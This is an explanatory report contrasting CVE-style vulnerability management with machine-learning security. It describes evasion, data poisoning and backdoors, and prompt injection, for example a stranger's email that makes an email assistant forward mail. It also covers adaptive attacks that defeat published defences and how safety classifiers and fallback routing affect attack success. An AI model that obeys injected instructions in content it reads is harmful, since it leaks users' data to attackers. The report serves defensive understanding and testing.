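# The gap between conventional cybersecurity and the security of machine-learning systems

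## How software vulnerabilities are managed, and what machine learning adds

Computer security has a routine for handling software flaws. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to the company or project that makes the software. The flaw gets a public identifier and a severity score, the maker releases a corrected version, and the people who run the software install it.

Machine learning complicates this routine. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, whereas in machine learning a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called *weights*, until the program's outputs fit example data. The weights and the structure they fill in make up a *model*. The routine still applies to ordinary defects in the servers and code libraries that a model runs on. But a few stickers on a road sign can make a model misread the sign even when all the code around it works as intended.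 There is then no faulty line to correct, and it is often unclear who is responsible for fixing the problem.

### One bug from discovery to patch

A web server with a buffer overflow sets aside a fixed block of memory, the buffer, for part of an incoming request, but the programmer forgot to check that the text fits. If an attacker sends a request that is too long, the excess spills into neighbouring memory. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can crash the server or make it run commands.

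Security specialists use separate terms for each part of this example. A buffer overflow is a *weakness*, a type of mistake that many products may contain. The missing length check in particular versions of this server is a *vulnerability*. The overlong request is an *exploit*, the input or code that takes advantage of the vulnerability. When someone sends it to a real server, the result is an *incident*, which Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define as an event that actually or potentially jeopardises a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that the system is accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised users can reach the system when they need it.

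The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which gives vulnerabilities their public numbers, also sets the official definition of a vulnerability. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an exploitable instance of a weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also has a broader wording, which does not mention code and covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

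When a researcher finds the missing check, CERT/CC's *What is CVE?* advises contacting the vendor before going public if the vendor can issue CVE identifiers, and otherwise contacting MITRE, which maintains the CVE Program. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps when a vendor is hard to reach. The usual arrangement is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the researcher keeps quiet for an agreed period while the vendor prepares a fix, and then they publish. The CVE Program lists such an embargo among the common elements of disclosure policies but does not impose a particular policy on its members.

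Organisations authorised to issue CVE identifiers are called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Many are vendors that number vulnerabilities in their own products. Others are open-source projects, research groups, bug-bounty companies and national response teams. Each CNA works within a stated scope, and the one whose scope fits best, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the vendor is not a CNA and will not request an identifier, the discoverer can request one from MITRE, the CNA of last resort.

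The US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, sponsor the CVE Program, which dates from 1999, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process* by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can reserve an identifier before the details are complete, and it rejects reports that turn out not to qualify. A vendor who denies that a flaw is real can have the record tagged as disputed. Every record must include a description that names the type of vulnerability, the vendor and the affected code. About 1,500 vulnerabilities received identifiers in the first year. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) report in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that the total was about 140,000 by August 2020.

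The next step is to score the vulnerability's severity. The vendor may do this, or someone else may do it later. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), rates technical severity from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker can exploit the vulnerability and how much damage follows.

Staff at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, have often added the details that CVE records lack. New records typically appear in the NVD within an hour of publication, and staff then *enrich* some of them. An analyst reads the references in the record and searches the public web for more. The analyst then picks a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that MITRE maintains and whose entries include "buffer overflow". The analyst also adds a CVSS score if the record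 lacks one and writes a machine-readable statement of which products and versions are vulnerable. An experienced colleague checks the result. NIST focuses this work on a limited set of records, including those for vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting and vulnerabilities in software that the federal government uses.

The statement of products and versions matters most to an administrator with thousands of machines. Spring and colleagues give the example of a scanner that finds a computer running version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server. The scanner looks up that version in a list and finds that it is vulnerable to CVE-2017-9788 and needs an upgrade, without anyone having to attack the machine.

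Spring and colleagues point out that, as a result, CVE identifiers drive vulnerability management more than the vulnerabilities themselves do. When US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD", and the NVD accepts no entry without a CVE identifier. Even a serious flaw is easy to overlook if it has no identifier. Ordinary software has this problem too. For example, a badly set file permission on one company's server is a vulnerability, but it normally gets no identifier.

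Finally, the administrator fixes or mitigates the vulnerability. A *fix* removes the vulnerable code, usually through a patch, or retires the system. A *mitigation* leaves the code in place but makes the vulnerability harder to exploit or less harmful, for instance by filtering out overlong requests before they reach the server. An administrator might filter requests first and install the patch a few days later. The patch removes the overflow from that machine, and a second scan can confirm the new version number.

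### The parts of a machine-learning system

For example, an email assistant might use a large language model, a model trained on text to produce text, to read a user's mail, summarise it and send replies. The assistant has six parts, and the ordinary process for managing vulnerabilities covers some better than others.

| Part | In the email assistant | What the ordinary process covers | What it leaves out |
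|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web pages, books, sample conversations | Break-ins to the servers that store the data | Malicious examples within the data |
| Training code | The framework and scripts that set the weights | Bugs in both | Little |
| Weights | A very large file of numbers | Theft of the file, or malicious code hidden in it | Behaviour that the numbers encode |
| Serving software | The server that loads the weights and answers requests | Bugs, as in any server | Little |
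| Application | The mail program and its standing instructions to the model | Bugs and missing access checks | Hostile text that the model treats as an instruction |
| Tools | Functions for searching, sending and forwarding mail | Bugs in each function | Well-formed but harmful calls from the model |

The existing process for managing software vulnerabilities covers many of the flaws in machine-learning systems. TensorFlow, a widely used framework for training and running models, has had buffer overflows like other large programs, including CVE-2018-10055. Spring and colleagues see no difficulty in handling such flaws through the existing process, and Bieringer and colleagues cite a later TensorFlow entry, CVE-2023-25661, as evidence that CVE remains relevant to machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks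 on AI systems, that AI is software and inherits the weaknesses of the software supply chain, such as dependence on other people's libraries.

Software vulnerability management does not cover some attacks on training data. Developers of large models gather text and images from all over the internet, and usually no single organisation controls all of it. The publisher of a dataset may distribute only a list of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the contents. An attacker who buys some of the domains on the list can change the training data by putting new material at the old addresses. The attacker doesn't need to break into any server, and all the software involved works correctly.

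### Attacks on what a model has learned

Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity. They classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals largely match the three security properties above, although researchers in machine-learning security tend to say "privacy" where other security researchers say "confidentiality". Attackers of generative systems, which produce text or images, can have a further goal called misuse, which means getting the system to produce something its owner has tried to prevent. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written for that purpose.

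**Evasion** alters a finished model's input so that the model gives a wrong output. In one experiment, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a sign classifier misread them. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift the answer, and can therefore use optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that makes the model output the class the attacker wants. An attacker without the weights has to send trial images and observe the answers, typically using fewer than 1,000 images with recent methods.

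Attackers outside the laboratory seem to need less than that. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake log-in pages that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 that attackers had altered to get past it. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation.

**Poisoning** alters a model's training data or weights so that the model misbehaves. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot, Tay, on Twitter and updated it in real time from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. Poisoning can also create a *backdoor*, which is subtler. In the first published example, researchers added a small patch to some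 training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class the researchers had chosen. Tests on images without the patch may reveal nothing wrong.

**Model extraction** uses a model's answers to learn about its structure or weights. If a company sells online predictions from a secret model, for example, a customer can send many queries and train a second model on the replies to do much the same job. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker cannot copy a model exactly but can build a different one that performs similarly. Attackers often use extraction as a first step, because knowing a model's weights makes evasion easier.

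**Privacy attacks** recover information about the training data. In *membership inference*, the attacker tries to determine whether a person's record was in the training set. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, membership reveals the diagnosis. Training reduces a model's error on its training examples, so one simple method is to measure the error on the person's record and guess "member" if it falls below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. NIST's taxonomy also classifies model extraction as a privacy attack, although it reveals the owner's trade secret rather than information about the people in the data.

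**Prompt injection** is text from an attacker that a language model treats as an instruction. For example, a stranger sends the email assistant's user a message with a sentence telling the assistant to forward certain mail to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the model receives that sentence along with everything else, and the assistant forwards the mail. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker never uses the assistant and only controls something it reads. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in.

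### Model flaws and AI software bugs

An *AI software bug*, such as the TensorFlow overflow, is an ordinary coding or configuration defect in a framework, server or application that trains, loads or uses a model. A *model flaw*, such as the sign classifier's response to stickers, is a weakness in a trained model's learned behaviour that an attacker can exploit.

A rough way to tell the overflow from the stickers is to imagine replacing all the software around the model with a perfect rewrite while keeping the weights. The overflow would disappear, but the stickers would work as well as before. Retraining the model instead separates the two less clearly. It does nothing about the overflow, but it may do little about the stickers either, because a new model trained for the same task often has much the same flaw. Bieringer and colleagues describe the known weaknesses of AI as generally independent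 of the particular model, and Vassilev and colleagues report that a single small disturbance, added to most images, can fool networks with quite different designs.

Some cases involve both an AI software bug and a model flaw. In the forwarding attack, the developer of the email assistant could have blocked forwarding to unknown addresses or required the user's approval. The missing check is an AI software bug that one release can fix, but the model would still tend to treat a stranger's sentence as an instruction, which is a model flaw. Extraction is a borderline case under the definition, because the model may be answering each query as its owner wants. The harm comes from the number of queries and what the attacker does with the answers.

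Conventional security has some experience with flaws that lie deeper than code. Spring and colleagues distinguish vulnerabilities in a configuration, in an implementation (the code as shipped), in a protocol that many products share, and in an algorithm. CVE identifiers fit implementations best, but have occasionally gone to algorithms. MD5, an old method for fingerprinting files, received one because researchers had learned to make two different files with the same fingerprint. According to Spring and colleagues, the last such case was in about 2008, so the people who run the process have had little practice with algorithm flaws. A trained model is also harder to inspect than an algorithm or a program. Anyone can read open-source code and look for a missing length check, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights in the same way.

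Specialists disagree about how much this matters. On We Speak CVE, the CVE Program's podcast, members of the program's board have presented CVE assignment as technology-neutral and applicable to artificial intelligence. Bieringer and colleagues say that adapting existing reporting processes to AI security is "doomed to fail". These positions are partly compatible, because a definition can be broad enough to include a model flaw even when the later steps (scoring, matching, patching) cannot be applied to it.

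### What the ordinary process takes for granted

The web server's overflow went through smoothly because five things were true of it, and nobody had to think about them.

1. **A stated security policy.** Everyone agrees that strangers should not run commands on a web server, whether or not the manual says so. For a classifier that is wrong some of the time anyway, someone has to decide which errors violate a policy and which are plain inaccuracy.
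2. **A discrete defect.** To decide whether a report describes one vulnerability or several, a CNA should consider whether each could be fixed independently. If a buffer overflows only when an integer overflows first, that counts as one. It is much less obvious how to count a thousand altered images that all fool the same classifier.
3. **An owner.** The vendor of the web server receives the report, usually has the first claim to number it, and writes the patch. Vassilev and colleagues note that with generative AI different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application.
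4. **A version number.** The CVE Program exists to tie vulnerabilities to "specific versions of code bases", in the words of NIST (2022), and a scanner has nothing to look up without one. Some models have no stable version: Tay changed with its conversations, and developers adapt published models into variants of their own.
5. **A fix.** For the overflow this is a length check, perhaps one line long. No comparable line exists in a file of weights. Vassilev and colleagues describe most defences against attacks on models as empirical measures, which developers adopt because they appear to work and which a new attack may defeat.

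## Prompt injection compared with SQL injection

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. In both, an attacker puts text where an application expects data, and the application acts on it as an instruction. Programmers can fix SQL injection by changing how they write a query, and the fix works against inputs nobody has thought of yet. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix and may never have one.

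### A database query and its fix

Applications use SQL, a query language, to get information out of databases. Suppose a shop's website has a box where staff type a customer's surname. A careless programmer builds the query by joining pieces of text:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
database.run(query)
```

If someone types Smith, the database looks for customers with that surname. The single quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. If someone types O'Brien, the apostrophe closes the quotation early, so the database treats the rest of the name as part of the command and returns an error. An attacker can type an apostrophe on purpose and follow it with more SQL that keeps the whole line a valid command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC),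 David C notes that one innocent-looking field can let an attacker copy or change an entire database.

The fix is a *parameterised query*:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?"
database.run(query, [surname])
```

The application now sends the command and the surname separately. The database first interprets the command, an instruction to compare each customer's surname with a value that will follow, and then uses the value. The command's structure is fixed by then, so the database treats O'Brien as a surname with an apostrophe in it and an attacker's SQL as a surname that matches no customer.

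Programmers still have to use parameterised queries everywhere, and one forgotten query can leave a site open to attack. But that is an ordinary bug that someone can fix by finding the line and rewriting it. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, and after a decade of breaches, better defaults have made it rare on websites.

### One sequence of tokens

The email assistant also combines trusted and untrusted text. When it summarises an inbox that contains a stranger's instruction to forward mail, it works as follows:

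1. The application gathers the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails into one prompt.
2. Software splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a number.
3. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the end, and the calculation starts again.
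4. Some of the output is text for the user. Some of it is in a format that the application recognises as a request to use a tool, such as the forwarding function, and the application runs that tool.

The first step resembles the careless database query, but the developer can't switch to a parameterised version. All the tokens go into the same calculation, so the stranger's sentence affects the probabilities of the next token, just as the user's request does. If that sentence makes a forwarding request likely enough, the application forwards the mail.

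Many AI services accept the developer's instructions, the user's words and the results from tools in separate fields. This interface resembles a parameterised query, but the service then joins the fields into one sequence, with special tokens at the boundaries. The service can prevent an attacker from forging those tokens, but it can't guarantee that the model will respect them, because the model learned how to respond to them from examples, as it did for every other token.

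The assistant's job makes it even harder to separate instructions from data. A database can compare surnames without understanding them, but an assistant can't summarise an email unless the email's contents affect its output. Many legitimate emails contain instructions, such as a request to bring figures to a meeting, and a good summary should mention them. The user may even ask the assistant to do whatever a colleague's last message says. So the email should influence the output in some ways but not others, depending on what the user wants.

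### The confused deputy

Older attacks such as buffer overflows and cross-site scripting can also make a computer treat data as instructions. In cross-site scripting, an attacker's text runs as a program in another visitor's browser. David C argues that defences against these attacks work because the underlying systems process data and instructions differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A large language model only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be".

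David C suggests thinking of the model as a *confused deputy* instead. This is an older term for a program that has more privileges than the person it serves and misuses them on that person's behalf. For example, a print service that can read every file on a shared computer might print a confidential file for someone who has no right to open it. The programmer can fix this by making the service check the permissions of whoever sent the request.

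In the email attack, the assistant is the deputy and the stranger is the person with fewer privileges. The stranger can't read the user's mail, but the assistant can. Copying the print service's fix would require knowing who asked for the mail to be forwarded. The forwarding request comes from the model, whose output depends on the combined words of the developer, the user and the stranger. Nothing in that output reliably shows whose words caused the request. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". A developer should assume that an attacker might be able to use any tool the assistant has, and should limit the tools accordingly.

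This argument is a strong reason not to expect current language models to offer a guarantee against prompt injection, but it is much weaker evidence of how often attacks will succeed. Of two models with the same basic design, one could follow an injected instruction one time in ten and the other one time in a million. David C says only that prompt injection "may" never have a complete fix, which leaves room for a different kind of model that does separate instructions from data.

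### Lowering the success rate

AI developers have three main ways to make prompt injection less likely to work.

**Training** teaches the model to prioritize its developer and user. OpenAI has automated much of this training. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company trained a model to attack its other models, so that it could find and correct their weaknesses before release. The company then trains new models to resist these attacks while still completing legitimate tasks.

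**Delimiters** are marks around outside text that label it as data. David C reports that Microsoft made injection harder with several marking techniques, and that even simple tags around the text can help.

**Classifiers** are separate programs that look for attacks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses some to inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In a setting called auto mode, another classifier can block a dangerous action after the model has chosen it, so an attacker has to get past both. A list of forbidden phrases is a much weaker filter because an attacker can keep rewording the same request.

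OpenAI's results suggest that training helps a great deal. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that automated attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time with direct injection and 3.77% with indirect injection. OpenAI reports that 99.79% of indirect attacks on the next model, GPT-6 Astra, failed, so the success rate for indirect attacks fell to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate.

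Some of that improvement may be specific to OpenAI's own attacker, since the company used the same approach to train Astra and to test it. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has a benchmark that provides an outside check. It contains about 1,800 prompt injections that people wrote in Gray Swan's public competitions and that worked across many models. The scenarios involve serious actions such as stealing data or sending money. On this benchmark, OpenAI reports an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's, which is still a large improvement but smaller than the drop to an eighteenth with OpenAI's own attacker.

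Anthropic reports lower rates on almost the same set of attacks. Against Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, the chance of a successful attack was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. The model had Anthropic's general safety classifiers but none of its defences specific to prompt injection. Nearly all the successes came when the model was operating a computer through its screen, where the rate over 15 attempts was 4.1%. The best model from another company in Anthropic's comparison had a rate of 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The comparison did not include Astra.

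Both models already have successors, which Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026; OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

### Stronger attackers

The Gray Swan benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks, and Anthropic warns that such collections can give "a false sense of security". A model may resist every known attack and still be vulnerable to a new one. Anthropic therefore also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through practice. For its browser tests, Anthropic used attacks that testers had first developed against an older Claude model.

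The table gives the results for Claude Fable 5.1. Each cell shows the share of all attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without injection defences | With injection defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
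| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The defences in the first three tests were the classifiers that inspect incoming material. The browser test used auto mode, which adds the check on actions.

The two coding tests used the same 40 scenarios and number of attempts, but Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The change was even larger for another model, Claude Opus 5. Without injection defences, the attack success rate per attempt rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. A low rate against one attacker may therefore be a poor guide to the rate against the next, because the rate depends on both the model and the attacker.

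These tests are deliberately harsh. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios used in the test, and Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target system and can't make hundreds of attempts without risking detection. The browser attacks, however, came from work on an older model, and nobody had tuned them to defeat auto mode, so the zero in that row is good evidence about those attacks but weaker evidence about an attacker who studies the defence first.

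The coding results also reflect a fallback to an older model. When Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity requests block Fable 5.1 from answering, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection, so the safeguard against dangerous requests appears to have made the system more vulnerable to prompt injection. Fable 5.1 may be much more robust than the table suggests, although the requests that reached it may also have contained different attacks from those that went to Opus 4.8. Customers get the combined system, so the combined rate matters to them.

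### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a defence stops 95% of prompt injection attacks, an attacker who sends 50 malicious emails has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

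The same formula shows why lowering the rate is worthwhile. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is only about 5%, and the attacker needs almost 700 attempts to have an even chance. That could be difficult for someone who has to write every attack by hand and avoid notice, but much less so for someone with software that writes and sends emails. With a correctly parameterised query, by contrast, the attacker's SQL has no chance of becoming part of the command, however many times the attacker tries.

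The formula also helps interpret a result of zero. In the browser test with auto mode, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, a true success rate of 0.27% would still have produced no successes about one time in 20.

But attempts are often not independent. In the browser test without injection defences, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. If the ten attempts per scenario had been independent, about 26 of the 110 scenarios would have had at least one success. Only ten did, because the 29 successful attempts clustered in a few vulnerable scenarios. The gap is larger in the first coding test with defences on. At a success rate of 2.05%, 200 independent attempts per scenario would break about 98% of scenarios, but Shade broke 18 of 40, or 45%.

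Suppose, for example, that attacks succeed 10% of the time in half of all scenarios and never succeed in the other half. The average rate is 5%, so the formula gives a 92% chance of success over 50 attempts. But the attacker almost always succeeds in the first half and always fails in the second, so the overall chance is about 50%. Whenever scenarios differ like this, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the overall risk and understates the risk to users in the vulnerable scenarios.

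VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the chance would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. Safeguards lowered the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts to 57.1%.

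Learning can push the numbers the other way. An attacker who sees how the assistant responded can improve the next message, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. The defender can learn too. David C recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and use of tools, because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack, and failed tool calls may reveal the early tries. If the defender then blocks the attacker, the remaining attempts have no chance. A formula that allows for all this replaces the single *p* with a separate probability for each attempt, given that all the earlier ones failed:

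1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ)

This version is always correct, but it is hard to use in practice, since nobody knows those probabilities in advance for a real attacker.

An attacker can also target many people at once. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, it would compromise one assistant on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all thousand people use the same model with similar settings, the email may fail almost everywhere or work almost everywhere, so an average of one can reflect a small chance of hundreds of victims.

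### Few recorded incidents

The probability that a particular company will suffer a breach depends on these rates, but also on how many attackers try and what the assistant can do. Public records of real attacks don't establish that probability either. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks for applications that use language models. Yet *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone.

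OWASP says public databases record fewer successful prompt injection attacks because security teams work hard to stop them. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because attackers have easier methods, or because victims don't notice that an assistant has sent something it shouldn't have.

OWASP's advice does not depend on which one is right. According to Coker, OWASP tells developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go. David C gives similar advice, and adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

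## Testing and scanning trained models

Developers of a web server can find a flaw such as a missing length check by reading the code, running tests or sending the server many random requests. They can also scan its files for known malicious code. These methods reveal much less about a trained model, and a developer who relies on them can easily overestimate its safety.

### What conventional tests rely on

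**Code review** works because a reviewer can connect a line of code to its effect. In the overflow example, the reviewer sees that the length check is missing. A reviewer can't do this with a model's weights, because each output depends on a huge number of them at once and no single weight represents a behaviour such as obeying strangers' emails. Researchers can trace some behaviours to parts of a network, but nobody can read through the weights and list everything the model will do.

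Unit tests run a piece of a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers, so the tester has to know those answers. A function that looks up customers by surname has a complete specification, which is to return every customer with that surname and nobody else. An email assistant has no such specification. Many different summaries of an inbox are acceptable, and whether the assistant should act on a colleague's request depends on what the user wants. Testers can write partial rules, such as that a small sticker should not change how a classifier reads a road sign. But a large enough sticker hides the sign, so somebody has to decide what size of sticker counts as small.

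Unit tests also rely on a program behaving the same way each time it runs. A language model's output usually involves some randomness, so the model can refuse a prompt on one run and comply with it on the next. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), a framework for testing AI systems, therefore recommends running each test several times under the same conditions and combining the results. The paper's 25 jailbreak tests found weaknesses in all nine models tested, but testing is much better at finding flaws than at showing that none remain.

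**Fuzzing** means sending a program millions of random or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer doesn't need a list of correct outputs, because a crash is always a fault. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches and steer later inputs toward unexplored parts. Neither method works well on language models. An assistant that wrongly forwards private mail doesn't crash, so somebody has to judge its output. Almost every prompt runs the same arithmetic code, so a tester can reach all of the code and still know little about what the model has learned. Testers also can't try every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible messages of just 20 tokens.

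**Signature scanning** compares files with patterns from known malware, so it works when attackers reuse their code. It fails against attacks on a model for the same reason a list of forbidden phrases does, and the flaw these attacks exploit has no characteristic byte pattern in the weights.

### No failures in 300 tests

Suppose a company tests its email assistant on 300 requests, chosen at random from the kind users make, and finds no failures. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is 1%, the probability of this result is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make it less likely, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, if *n* tests produce no failures, the company can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

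A 1% failure rate would still mean 10,000 failures a day if the assistant handles a million requests a day. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 tests aren't enough to show that. To lower the limit to one in a million, or one failure a day, the company would need about three million tests without a failure.

Three million outputs are too many for people to read, so a program has to grade them, and it makes mistakes too. Lempinen and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether each jailbreak had worked, and its judgments were right 92% of the time. At that accuracy, it would misjudge about 24 of 300 attempts, while a model that fails 1% of the time would produce only three real failures on average.

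An even bigger problem is that attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Suppose one in a billion of the requests users might make causes the assistant to forward the whole mailbox. Three million random tests would have only a 0.3% chance of including such a request. But an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly, and the average failure rate is then irrelevant. A web server might also fail on only one request in a billion, but its developers can look for the faulty line of code instead of the request.

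### Tests with an adaptive attacker

A useful security test therefore has to imitate someone searching for failures. Many developers of defences for language models have instead used a fixed list of known attacks, or a general attack program not adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested 12 published defences with *adaptive attacks*, which are designed to defeat a particular defence.

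The 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks or prompt injection. Some added wording to the prompt, some trained the model on past attacks, some used a separate filter, and some relied on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. The researchers largely followed each defence's original test procedure but assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Depending on the test, the attacker could see the model's weights, the probabilities of its outputs, or only the text it produced. The researchers used automated attacks and ran a competition with over 500 human participants.

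Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, succeeded 2% of the time with a benchmark's fixed attacks and 96% of the time with adaptive ones. For two defences that mark the trusted text or repeat it, the attack success rate rose from as little as 1% to over 95%. The filter PIGuard did better than the other filters, but 71% of adaptive attacks still got past it. Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, let through 76% of attacks when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

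The defences protected different models and faced different tests, so these rates cannot be used to rank them. Some of the conditions also favoured the attacker, who could see how confident a filter was in its verdict. In one comparison, at least one of hundreds of human participants broke each scenario, while an automated attack broke 69% of them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much effort each break required. They accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, and a defence that takes days of computing to break would deter many more. But the study strongly supports Anthropic's warning that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security.

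Image-classifier researchers had already learned this, and had also found that a test described as adaptive can still be too weak. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study that broke 13 defences whose developers had already tested them adaptively. Developers have an incentive not to try too hard to break their own defences.

### Adaptive tests since 2025

Ma and colleagues used a much weaker attacker to test ten defences against prompt injection. The attacker did not know which defence it faced, could see only whether an attack had worked, and had six rounds to improve each attack. The table shows some of their results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly vulnerable model. The fixed attacks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office and personal tasks.

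| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to remove injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters out suspicious text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to actions that fit the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard's rate of 28.0% is well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues measured. The weaker attacker may explain the gap, although the two tests differed in other ways too. Results also vary by model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard's rate rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time without any defence, so almost any defence would have looked effective.

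Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked better when the user's request was vague. On GPT-4o-mini, 17.3% of adaptive attacks got past PIGuard when the user spelled out exactly what to do, compared with 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as completing a to-do list. If the user hasn't specified which actions are acceptable, an attacker can write an injection that looks like ordinary content.

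Defences that restrict the agent's actions have resisted attacks better so far. Three of the four that Ma and colleagues tested kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of request. But such defences can also reduce the number of ordinary tasks the agent completes. With DRIFT, the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fell from 70.2% to 45.6%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested another defence of this type, Progent. It reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack was no more successful, at 2.6%. But the test used only one hand-written adaptive attack on one small model, so a better attacker might still succeed.

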